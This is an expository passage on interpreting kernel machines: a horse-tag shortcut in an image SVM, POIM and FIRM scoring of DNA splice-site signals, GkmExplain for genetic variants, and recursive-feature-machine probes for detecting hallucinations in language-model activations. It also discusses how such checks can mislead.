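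The edits show that the SVM responds to the tag, and the tags in the training pictures explain why it learned to. However, edits to individual pictures do not measure how much of the 80% depends on the tag. The tag cannot account for all of it, since four fifths of the horse pictures have no tag. Many of those pictures came from show-jumping events, and in these the SVM relied on hurdles and other obstacles.

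The SVM relied mainly on water to identify boats. Given a picture of a shipwreck on land, it found strong evidence against a boat and predicted "aeroplane".

Inspecting heatmaps one by one is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also shrank them to 20 by 20 grids and grouped similar ones automatically. The SVM's heatmaps for horses fell into four groups: horses with riders, hurdles, tags in portrait pictures, and tags in landscape pictures. The method also exposed a fault in the neural network. The researchers had padded the pictures to make them square, and the network used the resulting strips of plain blue as a sign of an aeroplane. Changing the padding strongly affected its output. The researchers had not noticed this fault when they earlier looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes.

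The horse tag can mislead neural networks as well. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) describes a network trained to detect unusual images, with horses as the unusual class. Its heatmaps highlighted the tags, bars, grids and fences. Lapuschkin and colleagues think their own network avoided the tag because it was first trained on ImageNet, a much larger and more varied collection.

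### Signals around splice sites

Cells copy genes into RNA, cut out stretches called introns and join the remaining pieces. Each intron ends at an acceptor site, which typically contains the letters AG, but most AGs in a genome are not acceptor sites. Sonnenburg, Zien and colleagues (2008), in *POIMs*, trained an SVM to tell real acceptor sites from false ones in the roundworm *C. elegans*. They used 100,000 sequences of 141 letters for training and 162,421 for testing. Given one real and one false site from the test data, the SVM gave the real one a higher output 99.7% of the time.

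The kernel counts the strings of up to 20 letters that two sequences share at the same positions. Each of its coordinates stands for a particular string at a particular position, so they are readable, unlike those of an RBF kernel. *Improving the Caenorhabditis elegans Genome Annotation Using Machine Learning* reports that using strings of up to eight letters instead of single letters raised the area under the precision–recall curve from 79.9% to 95.9% for an SVM that detects acceptor sites.

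An analyst could rank the strings by their weights, but overlapping strings make the weights ambiguous. Suppose that the output rises by 1 whenever a sequence starts with A. The SVM can represent this by a weight of 1 on A at position 1, or by a weight of 1 on each of AA, AC, AG and AT at position 1. The outputs are identical but the rankings are not. Sonnenburg and colleagues therefore score each string by its effect on the expected output:

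**Q(z, j) = E[f(x) | string z at position j] − E[f(x)].**

They call the table of these scores a positional oligomer importance matrix (POIM), where an oligomer is a short string. If all four letters are equally likely, A at position 1 scores 1 − 1/4 = 3/4 under both sets of weights. AA also scores 3/4, because it contains the A. To find the true length of a signal, they subtract the score of the best string one letter shorter. For AA this leaves 0, so the second letter adds nothing. FIRM later extended POIMs to other kinds of features.

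To make the calculation feasible, POIMs treat the letters at different positions as independent, so the score of a string z depends only on strings that overlap it. FIRM gives a suppressor a score of zero only if the calculation includes the suppressor's correlation with other features. Because POIMs leave out correlations between distant letters, they can give a nonzero score to a string that only cancels noise elsewhere in the sequence.

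The researchers first tested the POIMs on artificial data. They inserted the strings GATTACA and AGTAGTG at fixed positions in 1,000 of 11,000 random sequences. The POIMs recovered the positions and exact length of both strings, even when two of the seven letters in each were replaced at random. With four or five replacements, the POIMs favoured shorter strings but were still more accurate than the raw weights.

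They then compared the highest-ranked strings in real DNA with signals that biologists had already described. The tasks included the acceptor-site problem and finding where fruit fly genes start.

| Task and location | Known signal | Result in the POIM |
|---|---|---|
| Worm, at the acceptor site | TTTTCAG, then A or G | TTTCAGG and TTTCAGA score highest |
| Worm, about 43 letters earlier | AGGTAAGT | GGTAAGT and AGGTAAG among the top three |
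| Fly, about 29 letters before the gene start | TATAAA | several variants score highest |
| Fly, at the gene start | TCAGTT | several strings containing it score high |
| Fly, after the gene start | AGACGTG and variants | AGACGTG ranks 1,024th |

The second row has the most striking result, because AGGTAAGT signals a donor site and the researchers had labeled only acceptor sites. Introns in this worm are often so short that the donor site lies 40 to 50 letters before the acceptor site, and the SVM had learned to use the donor signal.

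The last row shows that a signal can be present even when it ranks low. Strings rich in C and G dominated that region. AGACGTG scored half as much as the best of them, and the researchers found it only because they searched for it.

A third task involved trans-splicing, in which the cell joins a piece of a separate RNA molecule to the front of a gene's RNA. Graber and colleagues had published motifs (short recurring strings) for two types of trans-splicing in 2007, so matches with the rankings could be counted. Sonnenburg and colleagues took the 40 highest-scoring five-letter strings from each of six regions around the site. These included 15 of 25 published motifs for one type and 18 of 25 for the other. Forty strings are about 4% of the 1,024 possible ones, so random lists would match about one motif in 25.

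This is good evidence that the ranking contains real signals, but it does not show how many of the top strings are real. At least 207 of the 240 entries in the six lists match no published motif. Some may be new signals or variants of known ones, and others may be noise.

### Scoring single letters and genetic variants

A POIM grows fourfold with each letter added to the strings it scores, from 1,024 strings per position at five letters to about a million at ten. Vidovic, Görnitz and colleagues (2015) write in *SVM2Motif* that people can typically inspect a POIM by hand only for strings of up to five letters.

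Scoring the individual letters of one sequence avoids this growth. Vidovic and colleagues tried it in 2016 on an SVM trained to detect two inserted strings. When a sequence contained only one of them, the SVM mislabeled it, and the scores highlighted the string that caused the error.

*GkmExplain* (Shrikumar, Prakash and Kundaje, 2019) introduced a method for scoring the importance of each letter in a DNA sequence to a gapped k-mer SVM. The kernel of such an SVM counts shared strings in which some positions may hold any letter, which suits proteins that bind to DNA without requiring an exact sequence. A second program, TF-MoDISco, then combines high-scoring stretches from many sequences into motifs. The two programs recovered a compact set of binding motifs from SVMs trained on data about where such proteins bind in living cells.

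Researchers often check such motifs against a library of known ones. *Conservation of regulatory elements with highly diverged sequences across large evolutionary distances* did this for motifs from mouse and chicken sequences that control genes in the heart. A match is reassuring, but researchers cannot use a library to confirm a motif that no one has described before.

Genetic variants provide a harder test. The analyst scores two versions of a sequence that differ in one letter, then checks whether the largest differences occur at variants that other evidence links to gene regulation. Shrikumar and colleagues report that GkmExplain consistently did better at this than two older methods: deltaSVM, which uses precomputed weights for short strings, and in-silico mutagenesis, which changes a letter and runs the SVM again.

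The choice of method may matter less in practice. *3D epigenome of glial cell types in developing human cortex* used all three methods to score variants linked to conditions such as Alzheimer's disease. Apart from some outliers, the scores agreed closely, with correlations above 0.99. But this agreement is weak evidence that the scores are right, because methods applied to the same SVM share its errors.

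Tests with inserted motifs also have limits. In *Towards More Realistic Simulated Datasets for Benchmarking Deep Learning Models* (2022), Prakash, Shrikumar and Kundaje, who also developed GkmExplain, criticise earlier simulations for using much simpler rules than real genomes do. A method that finds an inserted string in random letters may still fail when a signal's effect depends on its neighbours.

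### Kernel machines as probes of language models

Each layer of a language model represents text as a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a separate classifier that uses these activations to predict a property of the text, such as whether it contains made-up content (a hallucination). Many probes are linear, but Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, used recursive feature machines (RFMs), the kernel machines that reweight their inputs by slope. They trained one RFM on each layer's activations and extracted the directions along which its output varied most. They then trained a second predictor on the activations' positions along these directions in all the layers.

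The researchers compared this approach with linear and logistic regression, using either the best single layer or all layers combined. They also tried mixtures, such as RFMs on the layers and linear regression as the second predictor. The table gives the accuracy on four hallucination tests with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight language model:

| Test | Best method with an RFM | Best method without one |
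|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, question answering | 93.8 ± 0.2% | 93.5 ± 0.2% |
| HaluEval, general | 84.6 ± 0.5% | 84.0 ± 0.4% |
| FAVA | 68.4 ± 4.0% | 66.1 ± 3.8% |
| HaluEval-Wild | 70.2 ± 5.3% | 68.6 ± 5.7% |

The RFM methods came first each time, but the margins of error overlap in every row. Each HaluEval-Wild test set had only 50 queries, so the 1.6-point gap amounts to less than one query per set.

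Methods that used an RFM did best in seven of nine comparisons on detecting harmful, toxic or dishonest text, across three tests and three language models. Purely linear methods did best in the other two. When RFM methods led on dishonest text, they did so by at most 0.003 on the F1 score, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1.

Only one of the hallucination tests showed a clear advantage for the kernel machine. For the general HaluEval test, Beaglehole and colleagues reused directions learned from question answering. With a single layer, the RFM was 82.0% accurate, compared with 78.6% for linear regression and 71.0% for logistic regression. Combining the layers reduced the RFM's lead to the 0.6 points in the table. On the question-answering test, the single-layer RFM was the least accurate of the three. These results suggest that linear probes can extract most of the relevant information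 from the activations.

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about a concept, but the language model may not use that information. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on the inner workings of neural networks, points out that a probe can succeed on activations with no causal connection to the model's output. It recommends using probes only to form hypotheses and then testing these, for example by intervening on the model. The slopes of an RFM probe likewise describe the probe, not the language model under study.

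Sharkey and colleagues also warn that probes can pick up accidental correlations because there are so many activations. For example, if the made-up answers in a test were usually longer than the true ones, a probe could score well by detecting length. This would be the same problem as the horse tag, but harder to see. They recommend testing probes on data that differ from the training data. Reusing the question-answering directions on general text was a modest test of this kind.

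### Why some findings held up

People could recognise the horse tag and the splice signals. A tag in the corner of a picture can be tested by removing it, and a biologist can look up a string of DNA letters. A ranking of the 330,000 Fisher coordinates would also have described the horse SVM, but nobody could have worked out from it what to edit. Single activations in a language model are similarly hard to interpret on their own, so a probe needs labelled examples to connect them to a concept.

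The score also has to account for how the features overlap. Zien and colleagues demonstrated this by inserting GATTACA near the middle of random sequences and replacing one of its letters at random each time. The replacement sometimes matched the original letter, so about a quarter of the copies stayed intact. They trained an SVM on 2,500 sequences with the insertion and 2,500 without it. Ranking strings by FIRM clearly identified GATTACA, while ranking them by the raw weights could not distinguish it from irrelevant strings.

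The raw weights failed because fragments of GATTACA are more reliable signs than the whole string. The first three letters survive in about 68% of copies, so the SVM spread its weight over many fragments. FIRM's score for GATTACA includes the weights of all the fragments it contains. Both rankings came from the same SVM, so its accuracy could not have shown which one to trust. The researchers knew which ranking was right only because they had inserted the string themselves.

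With real data, the check requires knowledge from outside the model. Bach and colleagues also tested their heatmaps by replacing patches with random ones, starting with the highest scores. The SVM's output fell faster than when they chose patches at random, which confirms that the scores describe the SVM. But a heatmap centred on a copyright tag can pass this test as easily as one centred on a horse, so recognising the tag as a flaw required knowing what a horse is.

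A check is also uninformative if a wrong ranking would pass it. Guyon and colleagues selected colon-tumour genes by recursive elimination, and perfect leave-one-out accuracy seemed to confirm their choice. But Ambroise and McLachlan showed that this kind of check can give near-perfect accuracy even on shuffled class labels, so it could not have shown that a list was useless. Their corrected test refuted the claimed accuracy, but it did not show that all the genes were irrelevant. By contrast, the explanation based on the horse's tag would have failed if the SVM had still recognised the horse without the tag.

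The successful findings also did not depend on the exact rank of each feature. The tag stood out so clearly in the heatmaps that small changes in the scores would not have hidden it, and the trans-splicing comparison used sets of 40 strings without regard to their order.
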